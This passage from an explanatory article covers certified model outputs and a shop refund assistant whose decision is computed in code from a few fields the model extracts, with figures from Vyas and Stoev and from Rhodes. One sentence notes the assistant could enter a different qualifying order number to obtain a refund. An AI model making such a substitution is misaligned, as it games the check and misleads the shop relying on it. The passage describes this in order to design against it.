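The right-hand column contains no false certificates in 80 trials. Vyas and Stoev's guarantee comes from the design, because the model cannot write the value that the program certifies. The trials only check that the software works as intended. Vyas and Stoev don't use them to estimate a failure rate, and many of the trials repeat the same goals.

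The setup also remained useful. Gemini produced valid designs for 26 of 50 achievable goals on its own and for 44 with the checking program. Llama produced valid designs for only 33 with the program, mostly because it often stopped before reaching a verdict.

The guarantee covers only the equations in the program, so a certified drug formulation could still fail in a laboratory. It also assumes that the fixed values are correct. In the shop, the assistant could make the same substitution by entering the number of a different order that qualifies for a refund. The software should take the order number from the page where the customer opened the ticket, so the assistant can't choose it.

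### Computing the decision in code

The shop can go further and have code make the decision instead of the model. The assistant then only extracts a few facts from the message, and the code combines them with the order record. In a simple version, the assistant extracts one field, the type of complaint.

| Order record | Complaint in the message | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gift card, or delivered more than 30 days ago | Any | Deny |
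| Other product, delivered within 30 days, up to €200 | Faulty | Approve |
| Other product, delivered within 30 days, above €200 | Faulty | Escalate |
| Other product, delivered within 30 days | Not faulty | Deny |
| Other product, delivered within 30 days | Unclear | Escalate |

The lost receipt no longer matters because the order record proves the purchase. The headphones arrived 12 days ago and have a dead earpiece, so the customer gets her refund as long as the assistant extracts "faulty". The detail about the train can affect the decision only by changing that extracted word.

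In general, let r be the order record, e the extracted fields and g the code, so that the decision is g(r, e). If two contexts have the same record, their decisions can differ only when the extracted fields differ:

P(decisions differ) ≤ P(extracted fields differ).

The tester can therefore certify the extraction with the same method as before, and any upper bound on how often the fields differ also applies to the decisions. With several fields, the tester should count a pair as a failure if any field differs.

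Testing the decisions directly would give a bound at least as low, since some differences in the fields don't affect the decision. But the certificate for the extraction remains valid when the shop changes its rules. If the shop shortens the limit from 30 days to 14, it edits one number in the code. The model, its prompt and the fields stay the same, so the shop only has to repeat the test if the mix of tickets changes too.

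This works only if the fields are narrower than the decision. If the assistant extracts a field called "deserves a refund", the code just copies the model's judgement and the stability problem returns. Rhodes's method rejects checks like this, where the code only passes on a model's answer to the original question.

Stable extraction can also be wrong. Rhodes had a model extract the same fields five times from each record. The answers were perfectly consistent for 9 of 13 checkable conditions and 5 of 7 that needed judgement, although Rhodes had hoped for less consistency in the second group. An assistant might likewise extract "faulty" every time a customer complains about disappointing sound. To find such errors, people have to label a sample of tickets and compare their labels with the assistant's.

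Like the customer form suggested earlier, the code ignores anything its designer left out. A customer who missed the 30-day limit because she was in hospital is denied, however clearly she explains why. The shop could add a field for exceptional circumstances and escalate those tickets, but the assistant would then have to judge what counts as exceptional, and that field would probably flip more often than the others.

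For some tickets, the shop may not need a model. Vyas and Stoev found that a short program that used no model solved all 14 of their test problems in the two fields where a formula gives the answer directly. If customers fill in such a form themselves, the code can also decide without a model.
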